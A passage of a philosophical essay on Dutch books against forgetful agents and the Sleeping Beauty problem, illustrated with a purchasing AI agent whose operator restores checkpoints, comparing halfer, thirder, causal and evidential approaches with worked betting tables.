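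Briggs distinguishes the two kinds of loss by holding the bets fixed and imagining other ways the world might have been, including ways in which the agent would have had different beliefs. If the bets lose in all of them, the agent is incoherent. Suppose the operator does not reset the agent. The agent then holds the conditional ticket and the side ticket, and has lost 9.8 cents. If there had been a reset and an approval, those two tickets would have gained 40.2 cents, but the agent would not have kept that gain, because its restored self would have made the third trade. The loss is certain only because a change in the agent's beliefs would also have changed its bets, so by Briggs's test it shows self-doubt. For Lewis's original bets, where the agent cannot mistake its evidence, she counts only situations in which that evidence is true, and the bets lose in all of them.

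Briggs accepts self-doubt in someone who expects to lose their memory, so on her view the agent has no reason to revise its beliefs on Tuesday. The overnight change violates conditionalization, but the operator made it and may have had good reasons.

### Working out what the lost day contained

The three bets work only if the restored agent sells at 50 cents. But on Wednesday it has a ticket in its account, and it can ask how the ticket got there. Suppose the council approves half of all requests, and its notices are right 99 times in 100. The agent knows it would have paid 99 cents only after reading a notice of approval. Given that it holds the ticket, the probability of approval is

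(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

The agent has recovered its Tuesday credence without seeing the notice again, and it refuses to sell for 50 cents.

An agent that paid *q* dollars for a $1 ticket must have had a credence of at least *q* at the time. If it trusts that judgement and has learned nothing relevant since, its credence should still be at least *q*, and it will not sell for less. Buying and then reselling can then no longer guarantee a loss. The agent should still sell below cost if new evidence lowers its credence enough. If the council withdraws its approval on Wednesday, the old price no longer matters, and the agent should be glad to get five cents for the ticket.

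Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, defends forgetful agents in general along these lines. Bradley asks why, if forgetting exposes people to sure losses, no industry profits from it as insurers profit from people's dislike of risk. Bradley's answer is that a forgetful agent is safe from what the paper calls an explicit Dutch strategy, in which the agent knows, each time it makes a bet, the terms of all the bets and that they belong to such a scheme. (This is close to the fair-book condition.) In Bradley's example, the agent's credence that it will be cloudy falls from 0.9 to 0.5 through forgetting, and a pair of bets costs it £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it isn't. An agent that knew the second bet would complete such a pair could infer that its earlier credence was higher. It would then defer, at least to some degree, to its better-informed earlier self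 and decline the bet. Similarly, an agent that expects to learn something tomorrow can infer something about what it will learn if it knows which bet it will then find attractive.

Briggs and Bradley describe the same loss but make different assumptions about what the agent can find out. In Briggs's version, the restored agent sells at its new price without considering how it got the ticket.

Bradley also argues that a bookie with no more information than the agent cannot exploit its forgetting, because that bookie will not know which way to bet. Suppose the bookie in the street-closure example has also forgotten Tuesday, and on Wednesday decides at random whether to buy a ticket for 50 cents or sell one. By the agent's Tuesday credence, selling its ticket would cost the agent 49 cents and buying a second one would gain it 49 cents, so the bookie makes nothing on average. This argument offers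 less protection to a purchasing agent, because its suppliers keep their emails when its operator restores a checkpoint. The exploit needs a bookie who remembers and an agent that doesn't use its own records. The operator can seldom control what the bookie remembers, so it has to protect the agent by making sure the agent uses its records.

### What the records need to contain

A ticket without a receipt may not be enough to protect the agent. Suppose other agents at the company also buy approval tickets, so the account would hold a ticket half the time even after a notice of refusal. The restored agent's credence in approval is then only about 0.66, and it will sell for 67 cents. If it bought the ticket on Tuesday for 99 cents, it loses 32 cents. A dated receipt with the price and the buyer's name would have prevented this loss. So would knowing that the bookie offers to buy back only the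 tickets it sold to this agent, because the offer would then be evidence of Tuesday's purchase.

Records also have to be hard to forge. Arntzenius's traveller could learn the route from a ticket bought on the mountain path, unless the monks also put such tickets in the pockets of people who came by sea.

Philosophers have proposed rules for an agent in this position. Spohn, in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, suggests one for rearranging beliefs after forgetting. Spohn (2023) sets a backward-looking principle beside van Fraassen's forward-looking one and combines the two into what he calls the full reflection principle. For the restored agent, the natural mirror image of Reflection is

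*P*₁(A given *P*₀(A) = *r*) = *r*,

which is sensible advice as long as the earlier self knew more.

To follow such advice, the agent must know what it used to believe. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, discusses a related difficulty with conditionalization, which makes an agent's present beliefs depend on past ones that it may no longer have access to. Meacham notes that the difficulty does not arise when the agent knows its earlier credences. A written record can give a restored agent that knowledge.

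However, the agent sometimes needs to record its evidence as well as its credence. Suppose the council announces on Wednesday that it sent out some of Tuesday's notices by mistake. If the agent recorded only the figure 0.99, it can't tell whether its confidence came from one of those notices or from a phone call to the clerk.

### When the restored agent should not defer

Sometimes an operator resets an agent because its recent beliefs were bad. Suppose Tuesday's notice was a forgery, and the operator restores Monday's checkpoint to undo its effects. The agent was sure on Tuesday that it was right, but by Wednesday it has learned why the operator reset it and thinks its earlier self was deceived. It holds a ticket that cost 99 cents and now values it at 50, so keeping the ticket means an expected loss of 49 cents. If the bookie offers 51 cents, the agent should accept, which makes a loss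 of 48 cents certain.

Bradley describes the same pattern in a person who undergoes something like a religious conversion. This person can know about every bet in the scheme and still make each one, because the earlier and later selves each think the other is mistaken and bet to limit the damage. On Bradley's account, an agent is coherent over time if its earlier and later selves agree about which of them is better placed to judge, and the other defers. An explicit Dutch strategy is possible only when neither defers. Bradley does not conclude that such an agent must be irrational. For example, someone might refuse to defer to their later self because they are certain they are about to be converted irrationally, when they are actually about to learn something.

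A restored agent needs to know why the operator reset it. If the operator wanted to save memory or delete personal data, the purchases the agent made before the reset are good evidence of what it knew then. But if the operator was undoing a deception, those purchases may show only what the deceiver wanted the agent to believe. The agent can't distinguish these cases from a log that records every trade but not the reason for the reset.

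### Fifty attempts at the same bad deal

Resets can also cost an agent money when its beliefs about the deal are the same every time. Suppose a tent supplier offers a contract at $400 above the going rate. The agent's answers vary a little from run to run, and it accepts with probability 0.05. When it refuses, the operator restores Monday's checkpoint and the supplier tries again. If every new conversation starts from the same saved state, the supplier can do this without the operator's help by ending one conversation and opening another. The probability that the agent has accepted after *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table assumes that the supplier stops as soon as it has a contract.

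| Attempts | Chance that the agent has accepted | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $20 |
| 10 | 40% | $161 |
| 20 | 64% | $257 |
| 50 | 92% | $369 |

This is a large expected loss, but not a sure one. After 50 attempts there is still about an 8 percent chance that the agent has refused every time, and no finite number of attempts brings that chance to zero. A sure loss also requires the agent to find each bet acceptable when offered, whereas this agent turns the contract down 19 times in 20. Coherent credences and correct conditionalization therefore don't protect the agent. The supplier profits because it can keep offering the contract to an agent that forgets each refusal, and a single acceptance binds the company.

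The 92 percent figure holds only if the attempts are independent. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same message, fifty identical attempts are no more dangerous than one. The supplier would then have to vary the wording, and could learn from each refusal what to try next. If that raised the chance of acceptance to 0.1 per attempt, at least one of fifty attempts would succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

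A ledger kept outside the agent can stop the risk from growing with each repeated offer. It might be a list of offers and answers, or the execution log that some agent software already keeps, provided that restoring the checkpoint does not also roll back the ledger. If the agent looks up each offer and treats its first refusal as final, the chance of a bad contract stays at 5 percent however often the supplier returns. An operator who wants to let the agent reconsider could allow each offer three times, which raises the chance to about 14 percent.

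The agent can also use the ledger as evidence, as it used the ticket. Suppose it refuses 95 percent of bad offers and 20 percent of good ones, and initially considers this offer equally likely to be good or bad. One recorded refusal makes the offer almost five times as likely to be bad as good, and a second independent refusal makes it more than twenty times as likely. Unlike a permanent ban on the supplier, this approach lets the agent accept if the supplier cuts the price.

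The ledger doesn't improve the agent's judgement on the first attempt, and it helps only if the agent or another program checks it before the agent signs. The check also has to identify repeated offers. If the ledger lists offers by supplier, a supplier that returns under a new company name gets another 5 percent chance each time. Listing offers by item and price would catch the same tents at the same $400 markup.

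## Resets that leave an agent unsure how often it has run

The restored agent in the street-closure case knew it had lost exactly one day, but an agent may not know whether it has lost anything. Suppose the operator saves the purchasing agent's state on Sunday night and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the operator runs the agent from this checkpoint once, on Monday. On tails, the operator runs it on Monday, restores the checkpoint, and runs it again on Tuesday to see whether it makes the same purchases. The agent knows this plan on Sunday. But when it starts up, nothing it can read shows the date, so it cannot tell whether this is its first run or its second. How confident should it be that the coin landed heads?

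Adam Elga made this kind of uncertainty famous in 2000 with a human subject. Researchers wake Sleeping Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Halpern (2004), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, argues that forgetting is not the real source of the difficulty. His example is an agent that forgets nothing but does not notice time passing. Someone tells it when the experiment is over, which is after one round if the coin lands heads and after two if it lands tails. Until then it is as unsure as Beauty, who also lacks a clock. Halpern adds that many computer systems have no shared clock, and that computer agents normally forget things because their resources are limited. An operator could remove most of the puzzle by giving the agent a clock that resets do not affect.

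### Halfers and thirders

Let *P*(*w*) be the agent's credence in a possible world *w*, based only on its evidence about what the world is like. Let *N*(*w*) be the number of runs in *w* that the agent cannot tell apart from its present one. The halfer rule ignores *N*. The agent's credence in a claim A is the sum over the worlds where A is true:

*C*(A) = Σ *P*(*w*), over worlds where A is true.

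The thirder rule weights each world by its runs and rescales the result so that the credences add up to 1:

*C*(A) = [Σ *P*(*w*)*N*(*w*), over worlds where A is true] / [Σ *P*(*w*)*N*(*w*), over all worlds].

With a fair coin, the halfer's credence in heads is 1/2, and the thirder's is (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 2) = 1/3.

The simplest argument for 1/3 is that if the operator repeats the procedure every week for years, about a third of all runs will take place in weeks when the coin landed heads. In Elga's own argument, an agent that learned it was Monday should think heads and tails equally likely, because the operator could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. An agent that learned the coin had landed tails should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because it cannot tell the two days apart. Heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday must then all have the same credence,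 so each has 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that the agent has learned nothing about the coin. It knew on Sunday that it would start up at least once, and now it has started up, so its credence should still be 1/2. An example from Halpern makes this reply more tempting. Suppose the coin lands heads 99 percent of the time, but tails leads to 9,900 runs. A thirder goes to sleep almost certain of heads and wakes up 99 percent sure of tails, even though it knew it would wake up either way.

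Halfers disagree about what the agent should believe if it then learns that it is Monday. Lewis gave 1/2 to heads on Monday and 1/4 to each of the two tails possibilities. Learning that it is Monday rules out tails on Tuesday, and conditionalizing raises heads to (1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3. If the operator has put off the toss until Monday night, Lewis's halfer is then 2/3 confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads. A double halfer avoids this by applying the halfer formula again. Learning the day rules out neither heads nor tails, so the credence in heads stays at 1/2.

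| Credence in heads | Sunday | On starting up | Once told it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Betting after the agent learns the day

Lewis's halfer can lose money in the same way as the agent that did not conditionalize, by trading at one price on Sunday and another on Monday. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, showed how a bookie can guarantee this loss by exploiting the change in the agent's credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose that on Sunday the agent sells the bookie, for $15, a ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands heads. On Monday the operator tells the agent what day it is, and the agent buys an identical ticket for $20.

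| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket, sold on Sunday for $15 | −$15 | +$15 |
| Heads ticket, bought on Monday for $20 | +$10 | −$20 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The book is fair because the agent already knows that it is Monday when the bookie makes the second offer, so the agent learns nothing from the offer. It also makes no difference whether the agent follows causal or evidential decision theory, because it receives the offer in only one run in each world and knows which run it is in.

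Draper and Pust's Dutch book counts only against Lewis's version of halfing, although they present it as an argument for thirding. A double halfer, like a thirder, has credence 1/2 on Monday and so would refuse to pay $20.

### The same bet in every run

To exploit a double halfer, the bookie has to bet with an agent that doesn't know the day. If the bookie knows the day, the bet is unfair because the bookie has information the agent lacks. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, solves this by having the bookie sleep and wake with Beauty and lose the same memories. For software, the bookie could be a program that the operator restores along with the agent. Such a bookie cannot vary its offers by day, so it has to offer the same bet in every run.

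On Sunday, Hitchcock's bookie offers the agent a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. In each later run, the bookie offers a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's run | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's run | no run | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The agent loses $5 if it accepts every bet, but whether a halfer accepts them all depends on its decision rule, as Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002. For a causal halfer, accepting adds $10 if the coin landed heads and subtracts $10 if it landed tails, whatever the other run does. That bet is fair at a credence of 1/2, so the agent accepts it if offered a few extra cents. An evidential halfer expects its other run to accept as well, so it expects to lose $20 in total if the coin landed tails. It values the bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −$5 and refuses.

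Briggs found a matching Dutch book against thirders who follow evidential decision theory. It reverses the Sunday bet and changes the stakes in the later runs.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Monday's run | −$20 | +$5 |
| Tuesday's run | no run | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

An evidential thirder assumes that both runs will accept, so it expects to win $10 on tails. It values the bet at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0, so again a few cents are enough to persuade it to accept. This agent counts the second run twice, first by raising its credence in tails because tails contains two runs, and then by doubling the prize for the same reason. A causal halfer makes the opposite mistake and doesn't count the second run at all.

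Which of the two bets each kind of agent falls for depends on how much it values each bet when it starts up without knowing the day.

| | Bet of +$10 on heads, −$10 on tails | Bet of −$20 on heads, +$5 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | $0 | −$7.50 |
| Evidential halfer | −$5 | −$5 |
| Causal thirder | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| Evidential thirder | −$10 | $0 |

Two of the four pairings refuse both bets. Their figures differ only by a factor of 1.5, the average number of runs per week.

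### An offer that gives away the day

Halpern also proposed a Dutch book against thirders that would threaten causal thirders too if it worked. As Briggs describes it, the agent accepts a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On waking on Monday, it accepts one that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. A causal thirder values this second bet at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0. Whether the agent loses overall depends on what the bookie does on Tuesday.

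| | Heads | Tails, offer on Monday only | Tails, offer in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$15 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Later bets | −$20 | +$10 | +$20 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | +$5 |

If the bookie makes the offer in both runs, the agent gains $5 on tails, so the loss is not certain. If the bookie makes it only on Monday and the agent knows this, the agent can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Its credence in heads then rises to 1/2, which makes the bet worth −$5, so the agent refuses. The bookie can guarantee a loss only by making the offer once while letting the agent believe that it comes in every run. Briggs, who credits the objection to Hitchcock, concludes that the scheme relies on deception.

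The scheme is still a danger in practice, because a supplier who keeps a record of dealings with the agent may well know which run this is. A thirder that assumes every supplier treats all its runs alike will lose $5 each week to a supplier who doesn't. For each offer, the agent needs to check whether it would have received the same offer in its other run.

### Why two of the pairings are safe

Briggs proves that no fair book of this kind can catch a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. Suppose that the agent can accept or refuse a bet that pays *X*(*w*) in each run in world *w*. A causal thirder considers only what this run's choice adds, so it values the bet at

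Σ *C*(*w*)*X*(*w*) = [Σ *P*(*w*)*N*(*w*)*X*(*w*)] / [Σ *P*(*w*)*N*(*w*)].

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on the numerator. An evidential halfer uses the unweighted credence *P*(*w*) but expects all *N*(*w*) runs to accept, so it values the bet at

Σ *P*(*w*) × *N*(*w*)*X*(*w*).

This is the same numerator. Both agents therefore accept a bet exactly when

Σ *P*(*w*)*N*(*w*)*X*(*w*) > 0,

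which Briggs calls betting at thirder odds. With a fair coin and one or two runs, the condition is that the payoff on heads plus twice the payoff on tails must be positive. Hitchcock's later bet gives 10 − 20 and Briggs's gives −20 + 10, so both agents refuse both.

To show that these odds are safe, Briggs imagines a second agent that runs only once in each world. Whenever the real agent accepts a bet, the imaginary one makes one bet whose payoff in each world is multiplied by the number of runs there. In the coin case, this bet has the same payoff as the original on heads and twice the payoff on tails. If a bet pays the same amount in several worlds with different numbers of runs, Briggs multiplies by the expected number and shows that in at least one of those worlds the real agent does no worse than the imaginary one. The imaginary agent finds its bets acceptable at its ordinary credences.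 If it also conditionalizes, the converse theorem for conditionalization protects it from a sure loss. Any scheme that guaranteed a loss for the real agent would guarantee one for the imaginary agent, so no such scheme exists.

The proof assumes that the agent's credences about the world obey the laws of probability, that the agent updates them by conditionalization, and that there are finitely many worlds to consider. It also assumes that the agent knows when it will receive each offer, and it makes three further assumptions about the bets and the runs.

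Above all, the agent must be certain that it will make the same choice in every run it cannot tell apart. Briggs derives this from the runs having the same beliefs, desires and way of deciding, which requires every run to have the same information. An evidential halfer depends heavily on this certainty, because if it thought its runs chose independently, accepting a bet in one run would tell it nothing about the other. It would then value Hitchcock's bet at zero, as a causal halfer does, and lose $5. The proof therefore does not clearly cover an agent whose answers vary at random from run to run.

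Briggs also assumes that accepting a bet gives the agent no evidence about the coin, and that accepting affects its money only through the bet's stated payoff. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, presents a deal that violates the last assumption. On Sunday, the agent accepts a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. In each later run, it can say "deal". If the coin landed heads, saying so costs it $9. If the coin landed tails, it receives a single payment of $6, and only if it says "deal" in both runs.

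Let *m* be a causal thirder's credence that its other run says "deal", given tails. The value of saying it is

⅓ × (−9) + ⅔ × 6*m* = 4*m* − 3,

which is positive whenever *m* is above 3/4. A thirder confident that its other run will accept should also accept. It then finishes $1 down on heads (8 − 9) and $1 down on tails (−7 + 6). An evidential thirder loses in the same way. Some causal theorists would also permit the agent to refuse, since an agent sure that its other run refuses has no reason to accept. A halfer of either kind says no even when it is sure of its other run, because ½ × (−9) + ½ × 6 is −$1.50.

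Briggs's proof shows that thirders are safe from a sure loss on ordinary bets, so Schwarz goes too far in concluding that nobody has shown them to be safe. But Schwarz's argument does show how much the proof depends on settling each run's bet separately. A purchasing agent can't assume that its orders will be settled separately, since a supplier might pay one rebate if two orders arrive.

### Betting a share of the budget

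All these agents maximize the expected value of each bet in dollars. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, objects that an agent which bets repeatedly from the same pool of money should care about how fast its wealth grows. Suppose it can stake any fraction of its money at even odds. To maximize its expected wealth, it should stake everything on tails on Sunday and again in each run. It ends the week with either eight times its starting money or nothing, which averages to four times. If it does this every week, it will eventually go bankrupt.

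Abramowitz instead maximizes growth over many weeks in which heads and tails come up equally often. Let *a* be the fraction staked on tails on Sunday and *b* the fraction staked on tails in each run. Over one week of heads and one of tails, the agent's wealth is multiplied by

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) × (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*)².

The product is largest when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1/3. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for growth-maximizing bets, a bettor at even odds should stake *p* − (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of winning. A stake of one third corresponds to *p* = 2/3, the thirder's credence in tails.

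Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that favour growth is safe from a sure loss. Suppose Sunday's bet multiplies the agent's wealth by *s*ₕ on heads and *s*ₜ on tails, and the bet in each run multiplies it by *r*ₕ or *r*ₜ. The thirder accepts when *s*ₕ*s*ₜ > 1 on Sunday and *r*ₕ*r*ₜ² > 1 in a run. A sure loss would require both *s*ₕ*r*ₕ < 1 and *s*ₜ*r*ₜ² < 1, which would make the product *s*ₕ*s*ₜ*r*ₕ*r*ₜ² less than 1. The thirder's two conditions make the same product greater than 1, so no bets can satisfy all four.

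A halfer in this setting accepts a bet in a run when *r*ₕ*r*ₜ > 1, and it can lose money this way whether the coin lands heads or tails. Suppose Sunday's bet doubles its money on tails and costs it 35 percent on heads, and a second bet, offered in each run, gains it 50 percent on heads and costs it 33 percent on tails. The halfer accepts both, since 2 × 0.65 = 1.30 and 1.5 × 0.67 = 1.005. If it starts with $1,000, it ends the week with $975 on heads or about $898 on tails.

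Abramowitz rejects Hitchcock's Dutch book because a sensible bettor would refuse nearly fair bets of a fixed size, since repeating them eventually leads to ruin. For an agent with a $1,000 budget, this objection barely reduces the loss. A halfer who cares about the growth of its budget would want about 12 cents extra to take Sunday's $15 bet and 6 cents extra for each $10 bet, and it would still lose more than $4.70.

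The result is also weaker evidence about belief than its author suggests. An evidential halfer expects both of its runs to stake the same fraction on tails, so it also squares the growth factor for tails and stakes one third. Growth is a reason to bet at thirder odds, and Briggs's two safe pairings already bet at those odds.

### Measuring accuracy instead of money

Bets cannot settle what to believe for someone who has not yet chosen a decision rule, so several philosophers have compared the credences by their accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, penalizes a credence of *x* in heads by (1 − *x*)² if the coin lands heads and by *x*² if it lands tails. After tails, the agent holds this credence in two runs. If both penalties count in full, the expected total is

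½(1 − *x*)² + ½ × 2*x*²,

which is smallest at *x* = 1/3. If the two are averaged, the second term becomes ½*x*² and the best credence is 1/2. Briggs argues that causal theorists should use the total, because an error in one run does not cause the error in the other. She thinks evidential theorists should use the average. Accuracy then supports the same two pairings as the bets.

Schwarz defends the average without using a theory of choice. He asks which way of updating the agent should expect, on Sunday, to make its later beliefs most accurate. For an agent that never loses information, the answer is conditionalization with an adjustment for the passing of time. If only Monday morning mattered, the agent should wake up certain that it was Monday. But after tails, the reset would give it the same certainty on Tuesday, when it would be wrong. Schwarz therefore counts both runs after tails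 and gives each half the weight of the single run after heads. The best credences are then the same as Lewis's, with 1/2 for heads on Monday and 1/4 for each tails run, and heads rising to 2/3 when the agent learns that it is Monday.

One of his reasons for averaging is that counting each run in full would make an agent more and more confident that it had undergone fission (one mind continuing as two) without any relevant evidence. Another is that if accuracy scores are always positive, adding them up across copies would make it better to become many copies with poor beliefs than to remain one with excellent beliefs.

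Schwarz agrees that the agent's present evidence supports a probability of 1/3 for heads. The plan alone leaves four equally likely combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday, and being awake rules out heads on Tuesday. But he thinks rational belief also depends on what the agent believed on Sunday, and the threat of a reset prevents the agent from carrying those beliefs forward in the ideal way. He accepts that bookies can exploit the resulting beliefs. An operator has less reason to accept this exploitation, since Lewis's halfer loses $5 on the Sunday and Monday bets under either decision rule.

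Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, tries to refute Lewis from his own premises. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands, and can reason while she dreams. She has learned nothing relevant since Sunday, so by Lewis's argument her credence in heads is still 1/2. Some of that must belong to heads on Tuesday, because she could be dreaming then too. Her credence in heads on Monday, *x*, is therefore below 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out heads on Tuesday and conditionalizes:

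*C*(heads) = *x* / (*x* + ½).

This is below 1/2 for any *x* below 1/2. If she thinks while dreaming that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely, whether the coin lands heads or tails, then *x* is 1/4 and her credence on waking is 1/3. A software agent would be in the same position if its process started on both mornings but, after heads, shut down on Tuesday before receiving any work.

A halfer can object that the original Beauty does not dream. Ackermans answers that the dream contains no evidence about the coin, so it should make no difference to someone who bases belief on evidence. Schwarz does not base belief on evidence in this way, and he had already resisted a similar argument about an agent whose Sunday state leads to two runs however the coin lands. He says that having two runs on either outcome changes how the agent should update.

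Ackermans therefore also attacks the averaging itself. The averaging depends on when the agent loses its memory, which most authors treat as unimportant.

| When the agent loses its memory | Credence in heads that averaging recommends |
|---|---|
| After Monday, only if tails (Schwarz's version) | 1/2 |
| After Monday, however the coin lands (Lewis's version) | 1/3 |
| After every run (Elga's version) | 3/7 |

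In Lewis's version, an agent that runs on Monday after heads next starts up on Wednesday, with only its memories from Sunday. Heads now also leads to two later states, so Monday's run gets half the weight of heads. Each of the three runs the agent could be in has weight 1/4, so its credence in heads is 1/3, even though it knows on Monday that it is not Wednesday. In a more extreme case, tails leads to a million days of waking, and the agent learns the date on all but the first two. Averaging over the million days makes it more than 99.999 percent sure of heads whenever it doesn't know the date.

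Averaging only over runs that the agent can't tell apart repairs this and gives 1/2 in all three versions. But under the repaired rule, Beauty's credence should be 1/3 if she dreams and 1/2 if she does not. The rule also ignores how accurate her beliefs will be after she learns that it is Monday. If the accuracy of those later beliefs counts equally, Ackermans calculates that the best credence is about 0.42. As Ackermans concedes, the dreaming argument does not apply to Schwarz's version, because after heads Beauty would remember Monday and know that it was Tuesday. Schwarz's case for 1/2 therefore still stands for one schedule of resets. But it is hard to see why an agent's belief on Monday about the coin should depend on which state the operator will load on Wednesday.

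In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz discusses another difficulty, Kenny Easwaran's question about what Beauty should believe on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. After tails, the reset destroys whatever the Monday run has learned, so only the Tuesday run continues. Removing the 1/4 assigned to the Monday run after tails leaves 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, which suggests a credence of 2/3 in heads. Schwarz resists this conclusion. Whatever credence Beauty plans to have on Wednesday, she will have it once after heads and once after tails, so the most accurate plan is 1/2. He gives this argument in evidential terms and is not sure how to derive the same answer causally. A bookie could make a guaranteed profit by trading with an agent whose credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday and 2/3 on Wednesday.

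*Bayesian Beauty*, by Milano, defends thirding by arguing that the problem requires no new principle of updating. It represents the problem in a standard Bayesian framework, where the thirder's answer satisfies the usual principles of rationality, and uses this to explain why thirders avoid sure losses over time. Ackermans notes that the mathematics resembles the dreaming argument. If thirding is ordinary conditionalization, its safety is no longer a lucky result of pairing it with causal decision theory. But the thirder's credences alone do not protect an agent, since an evidential thirder has the same credences and still loses to Briggs's Dutch book.

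### Details that should not matter

Briggs has a further objection to the halfer formula, based on a case by Michael Titelbaum. A friend of Beauty's rolls a die before she wakes. If the result is odd, she will see red paper on Monday and, if she wakes again, blue paper on Tuesday. If it is even, the colours are swapped. The colour tells her nothing about the day, and she is equally likely to see red after heads or tails.

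Suppose she sees red. This rules out heads with an even roll, since she would then have seen only blue. The three remaining combinations of coin and die are equally likely, and each contains exactly one run in which she sees red, so the halfer and thirder formulas agree. Seeing the red paper therefore lowers a halfer's credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, and seeing blue would have lowered it by the same amount.

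Beauty can do this alone by tossing a coin ten times whenever she wakes and noting the sequence, which will almost certainly differ between the two days. Software agents often receive such details automatically, for example a random request number at the start of each run. A halfer that takes the number into account will have a credence very close to 1/3, while one that ignores it will stay at 1/2. The thirder rule gives 1/3 either way.

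Schwarz's averaging also keeps the credence in heads at 1/2 when the agent sees coloured paper, because it assigns weight 1/4 to the red run after heads and 1/8 to each of the two possible red runs after tails. But an agent that follows the halfer formula and evidential decision theory can lose money. If its credence in heads is 1/3 and it still expects its other run to choose as it does, it will accept the bets in Briggs's Dutch book and lose $5. Conitzer exploits this weakness with rooms of different colours.

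## Copies that reason alike but see different things

Briggs's proof protects an evidential halfer only if all of its runs have the same information. Two forked copies of a purchasing agent rarely do, since one may be reading a tent supplier's email while the other reads a caterer's. But they still run the same program, so what one copy decides can be strong evidence of what the other will decide. Conitzer used this mix of different information and correlated decisions to construct a fair book against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders.

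### White, black and grey rooms

In Conitzer's version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. Two fair coins determine the colour of her room. The first has a white side and a black side, and sets the colour of Monday's room. The second has a grey side and a side marked "opposite", and sets the colour of Tuesday's room. On "grey", Tuesday's room is grey. On "opposite", it is black if Monday's room was white, and white if Monday's room was black.

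On Sunday, the bookie offers a bet that costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, the bookie offers another bet, which costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin lands on "opposite". The bookie offers nothing in a grey room. The four outcomes of the coins are equally likely.

| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
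|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's room | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday's room | grey | black | white | grey |
| Sunday's bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday's bet | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday's bet | no bet | +$9 | +$9 | no bet |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Causal and evidential agents both accept Sunday's bet, which pays $21 on average and costs $20. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room, which rules out the last column. Each of the other three outcomes contains exactly one waking in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3. The probability that the second coin landed on "opposite" is therefore 2/3.

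A causal agent expects the second bet to pay ⅔ × 33 = $22. It costs $24, so the agent refuses.

An evidential agent also considers what it would do in a black room. The two colours play exactly the same part in the experiment, so if it accepts in white, it almost certainly accepts in black too. If the coin landed on "opposite", it will then gain $9 twice. It values accepting at

⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = $4,

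and refusing at nothing. So it accepts, and it does the same in a black room. It loses $2 however the coins land.

The bookie needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can also see. As in Hitchcock's scheme, the bookie can sleep and forget along with her. Beauty would accept every bet even if she knew the entire plan from the start.

On Sunday, the agent can see that accepting the later bets in both colours would lose $3 on average, because it would gain $18 half the time and lose $24 half the time. Conitzer traces the agent's change of mind to a kind of selection bias. Betting in a black room loses money only if the coins land black and grey, and waking in a white room rules out that outcome. The evidential agent therefore counts the gains it might make in a black room but none of the losses.

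The agent can accept without being certain that its choices match. If it thinks they match with probability *m*, accepting is worth 12*m* − 8 dollars more than refusing, so it accepts whenever *m* is above two thirds.

### Why the immunity proof fails

Briggs's proof multiplies a bet's payoff in each world by the number of runs there. When runs see different things, the relevant number is *N*ᵢ(*w*), the number of runs in world *w* that have the agent's present information. An evidential agent that accepts a bet paying *X*(*w*) expects a total of

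*N*ᵢ(*w*)*X*(*w*) + *c*(*w*),

where *c*(*w*) is what it expects to make in runs with other information. If *c*(*w*) is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses, it cancels out of the comparison, and an evidential halfer again bets at thirder odds. In the coloured rooms it does not cancel. If the second coin landed on "opposite", *c*(*w*) is $9 for an agent that accepts and zero for one that refuses.

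Conitzer explains that, from a causal thirder's point of view, an evidential halfer makes two mistakes that usually cancel. It counts an action's effects once for every similar run, and it gives no extra weight to worlds with several indistinguishable runs. In the coloured rooms, no world contains two indistinguishable runs, so the halfer's credences are correct and nothing offsets the first mistake.

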